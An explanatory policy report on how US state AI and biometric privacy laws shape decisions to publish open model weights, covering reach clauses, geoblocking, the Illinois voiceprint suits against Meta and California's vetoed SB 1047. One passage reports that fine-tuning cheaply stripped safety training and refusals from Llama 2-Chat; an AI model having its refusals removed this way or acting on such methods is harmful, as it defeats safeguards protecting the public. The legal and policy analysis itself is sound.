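# How state AI laws affect decisions to release open model weights

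## Why open weights and state borders conflict

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In 2024 NTIA, a US Department of Commerce agency, listed Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that had released open-weight models, though not always their most advanced ones.

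Several US states now place duties on AI developers whose models people can use in the state, even if the developer is based elsewhere. A company that runs its model on its own servers can respond by turning away customers from that state, but a company that publishes the weights can't, because copies move freely and it cannot recall them. One state's rule can therefore affect whether people in other states or countries get the model at all.

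Nearly all documented cases involving rules below the national level are American, though provinces and regions in other countries may have rules with similar effects that nobody has yet written about in these terms. The European Union and a few national governments are among the clearest comparisons because developers have excluded them by name.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

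An AI model consists of a fairly short program, which lays out the model's structure, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the program combines with the user's input. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted through training, that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Anyone who has the weights and the matching program has a complete working model.

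Most of what people call open-source AI is open-weight in this narrower sense, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out: the developer publishes the parameters and keeps the training data and training pipeline private. (Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an organisation concerned with AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models.)

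With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can decide whether to answer each request. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists other controls the developer keeps after launch: updating safety filters, revoking access, monitoring patterns of use, and shutting the system down. A developer that wants to leave a state can add a server rule that blocks requests from that state.

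A developer publishes weights by uploading the file to a hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, where others can download it. Anyone who then runs, modifies or passes on the model is a downstream user. Each copy works without further contact with the developer, which has several consequences for a law that applies only within one state.

Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Deleting the original page removes one source but leaves the copies on other people's disks and websites, which the developer cannot recall. Corrections are also harder to distribute, since a host can repair a fault for all users at once, while a corrected set of open weights helps only those who choose to install it.

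The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. Their requests don't pass through its servers, so it cannot monitor deployments, notice a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Hosts also have a narrow view of what their customers do with a model, as Tse and colleagues concede, but they at least know who is sending the requests and can stop answering them.

Confining a model to one place would require both powers. Someone in Oregon can download a model and, without the developer learning of it, carry it to California on a laptop, post it on another site, or use it to build a paid service for Californians. Building a location restriction into the model would not help much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on how easily users remove behaviour that a developer has trained in. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety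 training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. In another, Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Both experiments removed refusals of harmful requests. A location check would probably be easier to remove, because it would be in the software around the weights, where a user could delete it.

The largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or retrain, which limits who can use them directly but not where they can be used.

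The loss of control comes with the benefits that make people want open weights. Besides the inability to rescind access or monitor use, the threat-actor taxonomy lists three other distinctive properties, taken from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customisability, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building relies on the same independence that makes it hard for a state to regulate the model's use.

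### How a state reaches a developer elsewhere

A state needs some link to an out-of-state developer before it can claim authority over that developer. The developer may do business in the state, residents may use its product, or someone may be running the model there. Legislators specify the link in a reach clause, the part of a law that defines which people, models or acts outside the state the law covers.

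State legislators have a reason to write laws that reach developers outside the state. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), risks from a model "spread internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". A law that covered only developers with an office in the state would miss most of the models its residents encounter. The three clauses below link developers to the state in different ways.

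| Law | Words that set its reach | What has to happen in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, TRAIGA, § 551.002 | a person who "produces a product or service used by residents of this state" (one of three alternatives) | A resident uses the product |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed, § 1424 | frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model |
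| California, SB 1000, § 22757.1(e) | the producer of a generative AI system "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state" | The public can get at the system |

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) also applies to anyone who "promotes, advertises, or conducts business in this state", and to anyone who "develops or deploys an artificial intelligence system in this state". Use by residents is its broadest test, because it requires neither a sale nor that the developer know Texans are using the product. Releasing a model for free does not avoid the act, whose definition of a developer covers systems "offered, sold, leased, given, or otherwise provided in this state". A developer might still argue that a file of weights is not yet a "system", because the act requires a system to infer outputs from inputs, and a file does this only once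 somebody loads it. That argument looks weak for a model published in order to be run.

TRAIGA applies widely but places a light burden on most open releases. Several of its main prohibitions on private developers depend on intent, such as the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Section 552.105(e) also bars liability where "another person uses the artificial intelligence system" in a prohibited way. This protects open-weight developers from liability for misuse by strangers, the conduct they are least able to control. A developer deciding whether to publish has to consider both whether the law applies and what it requires.

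New York's RAISE Act is a frontier law, meaning it regulates the developers of the most heavily trained models. As first passed, it applied to any such model deployed or operating in New York, without specifying by whom. Its definition of "deploy" included making a model "foreseeably available to one or more third parties" for use, modification or copying. Uploading a model's weights publicly fit that definition because it makes the model available in New York, as it does everywhere else.

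In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that a developer that trained its model elsewhere and never dealt with a New York company could be liable under the RAISE Act if a downstream company used the model in a service offered in New York, even if the developer had forbidden use there. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and they oppose the law. The word "operating" in the act gives their reading some support, but they exaggerate when they write that the state proposals would compel every open-source model developer to comply. The RAISE Act as first passed covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, which excludes nearly everyone who publishes weights.

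The 2026 bill that rewrote the act (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats the scope sentence word for word. Its new definition of "deploy" drops the word "foreseeably", so a developer loses any argument it had that New York users were unforeseeable. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that California's frontier law has no such scope clause and suggests that New York's could help the act survive a constitutional challenge. The clause limits how the act applies to hosted models, since a host can stay out of New York, but a worldwide release of weights falls within it on the first day.

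California's SB 1000 requires the least contact with the state of the three. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and amends the state's AI Transparency Act, which deals with machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, video and audio. The text carried by CalMatters (2026) covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, even if no resident uses the system and the developer sells and advertises nothing there. The act previously applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. While the bill was pending, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) warned that deleting this threshold would extend the act to any generative system publicly accessible in the state.

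The drafters seem to have had downloads in mind as well as websites, because the same statute defines a hosting platform as a site that "makes available for download the source code or model weights" of a generative system. A host can make its system inaccessible in California by closing the service to Californians. But a developer that releases weights on Hugging Face and later deletes them has not made the system inaccessible there if other people still offer copies, since the definition does not require the developer to be the one offering them.

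Trying to keep a model out of a state would probably have different results under each reach clause. Under California's wording, a developer that effectively blocked downloads from the state would have a good argument that the law did not cover it, at least until someone reposted the file elsewhere. Under the Texas test, the block would no longer keep the developer outside the law once residents got the model another way and used it. New York's law might apply if even one company ran the model in the state. Even if a reach clause covers a developer, the state must still bring the developer before a court, and the federal Constitution limits how far one state may burden commerce in the others.

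In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that much of the problem arises because the bills assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. Slater proposes basing legal duties on what each actor actually knows and controls. Parts of these statutes already do this. For example, TRAIGA protects against liability for other people's misuse, and SB 1000 expressly exempts a provider from having to monitor what its licensees do.

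### What a developer can do

The simplest option for a developer is to release one version that meets the strictest state's rules. This resembles the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules to products sold elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that firms are more likely to sell one compliant product worldwide when making separate versions would cost more than making only one. Open weights are an extreme case, because a version meant for one state will not stay there. The theory also assumes that a firm can leave the strict market if compliance costs too much, but a developer of open weights cannot reliably do so. There are also some duties that the developer cannot ensure are met by itself. A host can mark every image its servers produce, but a downstream user can run an open model without the marking step or train the mark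 away.

A developer can instead write a territorial exclusion into the licence, withholding permission from people or companies in a named place. This takes little effort and leaves the file public. It gives the developer a legal claim against anyone who breaks the term, but it does not stop downloads, and the developer will seldom learn of a breach. It also rules out a standard permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work with few conditions. On Perault and Ramaswamy's reading of New York's law, the exclusion might not prevent liability anyway.

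A developer can partly enforce such a term by geoblocking, which means refusing downloads based on the user's apparent location. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models* describes how to do this. The developer turns on gated downloads, which require users to share their username and email address to get the files. The developer may also ask for other information, including a country chosen from a standard list. A further setting refuses users in the European Union, whom the platform identifies by IP address. The page describes no equivalent for a US state. A developer could ask users which state they are in, but would have to rely on honest answers. Even the EU setting doesn't stop someone who has already downloaded the files from passing them on to a person in the EU, and the MIT licence in the page's sample configuration permits this.

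A developer that offers only a hosted model keeps nearly all of the control it would lose by releasing the weights, but users can no longer run the model privately or offline, or modify it freely, which is most of what makes a release open. A developer may also delay the release in the hope that legislators will amend the law or a court will narrow it, and may lobby for changes in the meantime. The time available for this depends on when the law takes effect. New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, while SB 1000 was an urgency statute and applied immediately.

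A developer's most extreme option is to withhold a model from a jurisdiction, and it can do this for some models and not others. Meta said in 2024 that it would keep its future multimodal models, which handle more than text, out of the EU because of privacy law, but the text-only Llama 3.1 stayed available there, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*.

Finally, a developer can release the weights and accept the legal risk. Whether that is reckless depends on the penalty and on how likely a state is to pursue a distant company or hobbyist. SB 1000 sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. The RAISE Act as first passed allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the 2026 bill cut that maximum to $1 million.

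### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer values access to states A, B and C at 5, 3 and 2, and complying with their laws costs 1, 1 and 4. Complying with state C's law therefore costs more than access to the state is worth to the developer.

If the developer hosts the model, it serves A and B, closes the service in C and nets (5 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 6. If it publishes the weights, the model will reach all three states and the developer must bear all three costs, which leaves 10 − 6 = 4. Publishing is still profitable, but less so than hosting. If the cost of complying in C rises to 11, hosting still nets 6, because the developer was not serving C anyway. Publishing now nets 10 − 13 = −3, so a developer whose only choice is to publish or not will withhold the weights everywhere. People in A and B lose the open model even though their own states' laws have not changed.

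| Choice | Net value if C's law costs 4 | Net value if C's law costs 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, closed in C | 6 | 6 |
| Open weights, complying in all three states | 4 | −3 |
| Open weights, licence excludes C | 6 minus remaining liability | 6 minus remaining liability |
| Open weights, C's law ignored | 8 minus expected penalty | 8 minus expected penalty |

A licence that excludes C gives up the 2 that C was worth, leaving 6, and saves the cost of complying there. Some liability remains, since people in C may use the model anyway. If compliance costs 11, release is worthwhile under this licence only if that liability is below 6. If compliance costs 4, the licence beats full compliance only if the liability is below 2. Ignoring C's law keeps C's 2, for a total of 8 before any expected penalty, so the licence is the better choice only if it lowers that penalty by more than 2. It may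 not do so if C's courts give no weight to a term that nobody can enforce.

The example assumes that a state is worth the same to the developer whether the model is open or hosted, although hosting brings in fees and openness brings adoption and goodwill. It also assumes that full compliance is possible at some price, that C's law applies to the developer, and that the developer counts only its own gains and costs, not what users would gain from the model or any harm that C's law prevents. Finally, it adds up the costs of complying in each state as if work done for one never helped in another. Where states copy each other's rules, a single safety document may satisfy two of them, which makes the burden on an open release smaller than the sum.

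## Biometric privacy laws in Illinois and Texas

Some of the clearest cases of companies blocking an AI product in particular US states result from laws on biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or voice that can identify a person. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, and Texas has a similar law, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI). Companies have responded by withdrawing services they run themselves, such as face filters and voice demos. In May 2026, seven Illinois residents raised a harder problem for open weights when they sued Meta, partly for publishing voice models.

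### What the two laws forbid

BIPA applies to fingerprints, scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, and voiceprints, as the law firm behind Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains. A voiceprint is a mathematical description of the features that make a voice recognisable, such as pitch, timbre and accent. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit against Meta, goes through the act's five main duties. A company that handles biometric data must:

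- (a) publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them;
- (b) tell each person in writing, before collecting anything, what the data are for and how long it will keep them, and get a written release;
- (c) not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data;
- (d) not disclose or disseminate the data, with a few exceptions;
- (e) protect the data with reasonable care, and at least as carefully as its other confidential information.

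In Illinois, people whose data a company mishandles can sue it themselves. The state reduced the penalties in 2024 after a surge of lawsuits, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026), but a company still owes $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The total depends on what counts as one violation. The law firm Loevy & Loevy, citing an April 2026 federal appeals ruling, claims damages once per person for each duty it says Meta broke. Under that method, a company that negligently broke one duty would owe each person $1,000, and a company that recklessly broke all five would owe each person $25,000. For a hypothetical class of 10,000 people, the total would be between $10 million and $250 million.

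Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) report in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* that in January 2026 an Illinois judge allowed a suit over Apple's voice assistant, Siri, to proceed as a class action. Apple had roughly 2.6 to 3.9 million Siri users in the state. If all of them belonged to the class and each won $1,000, Apple would owe at least $2.6 billion.

CUBI (section 503.001 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code) also covers voiceprints. A company must inform people and get their consent before it captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, and each violation can cost up to $25,000. Private citizens cannot sue, because Texas, like Washington, leaves enforcement of its biometric law to government lawyers, as NBC Chicago explained in 2022.

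Texas has since narrowed its law. TRAIGA, the state's 2025 AI act, amended CUBI to exempt the use of biometric identifiers in developing, training or disseminating AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. BIPA has no such exemption, so a developer releasing the weights of a voice model today faces more legal risk in Illinois than in Texas.

Meta has settled three cases under the two laws for a total of more than $2.1 billion. It paid $650 million to settle a BIPA suit over Facebook's photo-tagging feature, which suggested names for faces, and a court gave final approval in 2021. It settled a second BIPA case, over Instagram, for $68.5 million in 2023, and in 2024 it paid Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims under CUBI. Facebook denied breaking the law in the photo-tagging case, and a settlement does not establish that it did. From 2021 on, anyone at Meta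 considering a new face or voice product would have had at least the first settlement in mind.

### What companies withdrew

In May 2022 Meta switched off augmented-reality effects, including face filters and avatars, for users in Texas and Illinois. Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* reported that the change applied to Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and Portal, Meta's video-calling device. Meta denied that the effects were facial recognition or that either state's law covered them. It said it was acting "to prevent meritless and distracting litigation" and planned to bring the effects back with an opt-in system. The Texas attorney general had sued the company over facial recognition earlier that year.

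Meta's removal of face filters in Illinois and Texas is good evidence that a state law can lead a company to withdraw a product even when the company thinks the law doesn't apply. Meta only had to decide that the filters in those two states were worth less than the trouble of defending them, whether or not it expected to lose in court.

In late 2023 Meta announced Audiobox, a generative model that produces speech and sound effects from text descriptions and short voice samples. Visitors to its online demo could record a sentence and hear a copy of their voice read other text. A notice on the demo restricted it to people outside Illinois and Texas. VentureBeat's reporter linked the restriction to laws in those states on collecting audio of this kind, but the article doesn't quote Meta giving that reason. The explanation is plausible, since the demo collected voices and the two states were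 the same as in 2022.

Meta did not publish Audiobox's weights either, but state law is a much weaker explanation for that decision. In *Audiobox* (2023), Meta said it was giving the model to a hand-picked group of researchers under a research-only licence, which it described as part of responsible research. It mentioned concerns about voice impersonation but did not mention Illinois, Texas or biometric law. Meta had also withheld the weights of Audiobox's predecessor, Voicebox, in June 2023, citing the potential for misuse. Meta may have discussed BIPA privately, but the public record shows only that it closed the demo to Illinois and Texas and gave a different reason for withholding the weights.

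The Speech Accessibility Project, an academic project run from the Beckman Institute at the University of Illinois, gives the most direct statement that state law was the cause. It records people with different types of speech and disabilities to make speech recognition work better for them. It accepts adults from the United States and Canada, but states on its sign-up page that it cannot recruit from Illinois, Texas or Washington "because of their state privacy laws". Volunteers already go through an informed consent process, so the project seems to have judged that this process did not remove the risk, or that adapting it for three states was not worth the effort. The decision affects the data from which others build models. People with speech disabilities in those three states cannot contribute their voices, though they can still use the resulting software.

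### Why a demo can exclude a state and a weights file cannot

The Audiobox demo ran on Meta's servers, so Meta could block visitors whose IP addresses pointed to Illinois. By February 2026, Meta had taken the demo down for everyone.

If Meta had published the Audiobox weights, it would have lost both powers, as with any open release, but it would also have received no recordings from users. Publishing the weights might therefore have reduced Meta's exposure to BIPA over users' voices, because whoever ran the model would have collected the recordings instead. A startup that used the weights to offer voice cloning to Illinois customers, for example, would have had to get their written consent itself.

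A developer can still try to control who gets the file. The page where Meta distributes SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines objects in images and video, has a form that users must complete before downloading. It asks for their name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and requires them to accept the licence. A field labelled "geo: ip_location" also records a location derived from their IP address. An IP address often points to a particular US state, so a developer could turn down requests that appear to come from Illinois. However, the SAM 3 form does not exclude any place, and the only location it asks users to supply is their country.

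The location in the form is that of the internet connection used to make the request. Someone in Chicago can appear to be in Ohio by using a virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere, or can download the file to a rented server in Virginia. The sample code on the SAM 3 page runs the model without checking where the user's machine is. As with Hugging Face's EU block, people who get a copy from another user never see the form.

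A gate does give the developer a list of the people who downloaded the model directly. The developer could use that list to send a correction or a legal notice, and the plaintiffs in the Meta case are asking for such a notice.

### The complaint over Meta's voice models

The seven plaintiffs filed their suit on 12 May 2026 in the federal court in Chicago. They are the broadcast journalists Carol Marin and Philip Rogers, the podcasters Alison Flowers, Robin Amer and Yohance Lacour, and the audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif. They allege that Meta trained four voice models on recordings of people like them without notice or consent, and that the training extracted their voiceprints and stored them in the models' weights.

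| Model | Announced | Public weights? | What Meta disclosed about the training speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) | May 2023 | Yes | More than 1,100 languages, partly from religious recordings |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | No | Over 50,000 hours of English, plus about 50,000 hours of multilingual audiobooks |
| SeamlessM4T | August 2023 | Yes | A large multilingual collection |
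| Audiobox | November 2023 | No, selected researchers only | About 160,000 hours, including audiobooks and podcasts |

The plaintiffs' claim under duty (b) concerns collection, which they say happened when Meta trained the models. Under duty (d), they allege that Meta unlawfully disseminated the weights by passing them between its own affiliates, by sending them to cloud providers and contractors, and by publishing some of them. Loevy & Loevy call publication the most consequential "because it is irreversible". They also cite it under duty (e), arguing that a company cannot be protecting data it has put on the internet.

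The plaintiffs ask the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed voices. For models already published, they want Meta to stop distributing them, revoke licences, send takedown requests and notify known licensees. They ask for "all reasonable measures", which suggests that their lawyers know a full recall is impossible.

Blocking access in Illinois would not have avoided these claims. The newer AI laws apply based on where people use a model or can get it, but the proposed class here consists of people whose recordings were made in Illinois. If Meta had published MMS everywhere except Illinois, a plaintiff could still argue that Meta had collected a Chicago narrator's voiceprint and distributed it in the other 49 states. Only a change before training would help, such as getting consent or leaving out Illinois recordings, and it is often hard to tell where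 a recording comes from. The plaintiffs respond that their recordings included their names and information linking them to Chicago.

The plaintiffs also use Meta's past caution against it. They allege that Meta offers an AI voice-translation feature for Reels, its short videos, in every state except Illinois and Texas, and they treat this as an admission that BIPA covers Meta's voice products. They also argue that Meta saw the danger of releasing Voicebox, a voice model, but released other voice models anyway. A court need not accept either inference. Meta's 2022 statement shows that a company can withhold a feature from a state while denying that the state's law applies, and Meta's stated worry about Voicebox was misuse, not whether the people in the training data had consented. But if the plaintiffs' argument succeeds, developers will have a reason to avoid visible precautions, since blocking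 a feature in one state or withholding one model could be used as evidence against them in cases about their other products.

The plaintiffs overstate how much Meta had paid in biometric settlements when it released the three models of mid-2023. They put the total at more than $2 billion, but that includes the $1.4 billion Texas settlement, which by their own dates came in 2024. The total at the time was at most about $720 million. That was still ample warning about BIPA, but the amount matters to whether Meta acted recklessly, which would raise the damages from $1,000 to $5,000.

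### Whether the weights contain anyone's voiceprint

The plaintiffs have to show that Meta used their recordings. They plead this "on information and belief", meaning they expect to prove it but cannot yet, because Meta has not disclosed all its sources. They argue that Meta's researchers describe using long, clean recordings by a single named speaker, like theirs.

The evidence supports the objection to training better than the objection to publication. Five of the seven plaintiffs make audiobooks or podcasts. Recordings of both kinds appear in the known training data of Voicebox and Audiobox, whose weights Meta did not publish. The weights of MMS are public, but the training sources Meta has identified for it are religious recordings, though Meta did not say where all of the English data came from.

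Even if the recordings were in the training data, it is unclear whether the weights contain a voiceprint of each speaker. Loevy & Loevy point out that Voicebox can imitate a voice from a two-second sample, and reason that it must have learned to represent what makes each speaker distinctive. This ability shows that the model learned how voices differ in general. It is weak evidence that anyone could extract Carol Marin's voiceprint from the weights, because the model can also imitate people whose voices were not in its training data, using the sample for what is distinctive about them. Stronger evidence would be a test in which the model reproduced a plaintiff's voice without a sample, but the plaintiffs report no such test.

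An older case, *Delgado v. Meta*, may help them. It concerns audio that Meta collected through Facebook and Messenger. According to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*, Meta argued that the plaintiff had described only a voice recording and not a voiceprint. In 2024 the court rejected most of Meta's arguments for dismissal. In June 2026 the judge refused to end the case because the two sides still disputed whether Meta's voice systems and account data could identify users, Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*. Barnes & Thornburg take the ruling to mean that a company runs a risk if its voice data could identify people, even if it never uses the data that way. Meta could reply that the audio in *Delgado* came from people with accounts, whereas a file of weights blends a vast number of speakers and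 has no names attached.

If the court accepts that weights contain voiceprints, keeping them private will not protect a developer much. Under the plaintiffs' theory, Meta already broke duty (d) when it sent the weights to a cloud provider. They count damages once per person for each duty, so publishing the same weights would add little or nothing to the statutory damages. But it would make the breach easier to prove and harder to undo. A developer worried about this suit has more reason to change what it trains on than to stop publishing.

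### Where the cases stand

The same seven people have filed related suits against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that they also allege Nvidia commercially distributed models built on their voiceprints. Independent musicians have brought similar BIPA claims against Google and the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs.

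Meta and Google asked the court to dismiss their cases in late July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In August the nine suits were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. Apple's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs had shown only that their recordings were on the internet and had offered no facts suggesting that Apple had trained on them. Meta called the claim against it incorrect and said it tells people how it uses their data. No rulings on the motions to dismiss had been reported by mid-September, so it remained unsettled whether publishing a voice model can count as disseminating a voiceprint.

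## California's vetoed bill SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was written for AI developers, unlike the 2008 privacy law that the Illinois plaintiffs are trying to apply to model weights. The bill led to the first full dispute over whether a state should hold developers responsible for what happens to weights they have released. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times, according to the version history in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), and passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

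### What the final text required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only if that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model at its release in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the 10²⁶ threshold, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

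The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

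Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and tampering, and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would also have banned release if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative model would cause or materially enable such a harm.

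Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met this standard, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

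The bill's shutdown requirement covered training, and any models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the bill's supporters, explains that a developer does not control other people's copies of weights it has released, so the bill would not have required it to be able to shut them down.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the duties itself. Understanding AI estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million at the time, so 3 × 10²⁵ would have cost about $30 million. Anyone who did less fine-tuning would have had no duties, and the original developer would still have had to consider what derivatives of its model might do.

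The bill's final wording on derivatives seems to contain a mistake. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Taken literally, this left out cheap fine-tuning, including the kind that stripped the safety training from a Llama 2 model for under $200. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the June version of the clause had no minimum cost. A court might have read the bill to cover cheap fine-tuning anyway, because the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications and listed fine-tuning among them. The clause was confusing enough that Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, described the maximum of 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a minimum.

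Only the attorney general could sue over a breach of the safety duties. The main civil penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. This penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also award damages and issue orders. The bill voided licence terms that shifted this liability from developers to users.

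Wiener maintained that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, but the text had no clause defining its geographic reach. Under his interpretation, a developer that blocked downloads from California would still have been covered if it did other business there.

### How the drafts changed

The spring drafts posed a greater risk to open-weight developers than the final bill did. The April text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying that this person had to be the developer. Read broadly, it required developers to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, which they cannot do after publishing the weights.

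| | April 2024 draft | June 2024 committee text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| When a fine-tuner became the developer | No threshold | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
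| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | All copies held by "a person" | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

Legislators made the first large concessions in June, when they dropped the test based on similar performance and added the $100 million minimum. The dropped test would have brought more models under the bill as training methods improved.

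Amendments to SB 1047 also changed the point at which a fine-tuner took over responsibility from the original developer. An interim draft had set it at 25% of the computing used to train the original model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The change slightly increased how much fine-tuning the original developer had to answer for if the model only just reached the 10²⁶ threshold, but cut that amount by nearly 90% if the model was trained with ten times as much computing.

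Opponents called the shutdown duty a "kill switch", and the dispute over it lasted until August. In July Wiener wrote to two of the bill's critics, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. He said in the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that the words about control applied only to derivatives, so a developer would still have to be able to shut down the covered model itself wherever it was.

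The bill could be read either way. It counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, which supported Wiener's reading, but the line about covered models did not mention control. Legislators settled the question in August by adding "controlled by a developer" to that line too.

On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, three organisations that support open AI development, wrote to Wiener. They supported the bill's goals and its plan for a public computing cluster (Mozilla, 2024). They asked him to define "reasonable assurance" more clearly and to reconsider requiring developers to identify tests that would prove a model and its derivatives safe. They also objected to letting a proposed new agency decide which models the bill covered, and to a definition of open-source AI that excluded models released with some restrictions.

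A week later, Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* announced changes that met several of these requests. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Developers would record their specific tests before release, when they had a model to test, instead of before training. The amendments also abolished the proposed agency and gave its power over the thresholds to an existing agency. They removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuners. The final text does not define open-source AI.

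The amendments did not satisfy Mozilla, which asked Newsom on 30 August, after the bill had passed, to consider the "serious harms" the bill might do to open source. The amendments had removed duties that no open-weight developer could have met, such as shutting down other people's copies. But the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases still applied to derivatives the developer did not control.

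### Whether liability would have ended open release

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, made the main objection in a letter of 7 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused the model, and that the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". Her argument assumes that developers cannot prevent misuse of the copies they release.

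The premise that developers cannot prevent misuse is largely true. The Assembly committee's staff, who favoured the bill, raised the same problem. They cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI told customers that its models' behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. That is roughly one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. Yet the bill would have held developers responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the computing needed to train the smallest covered model. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across that range.

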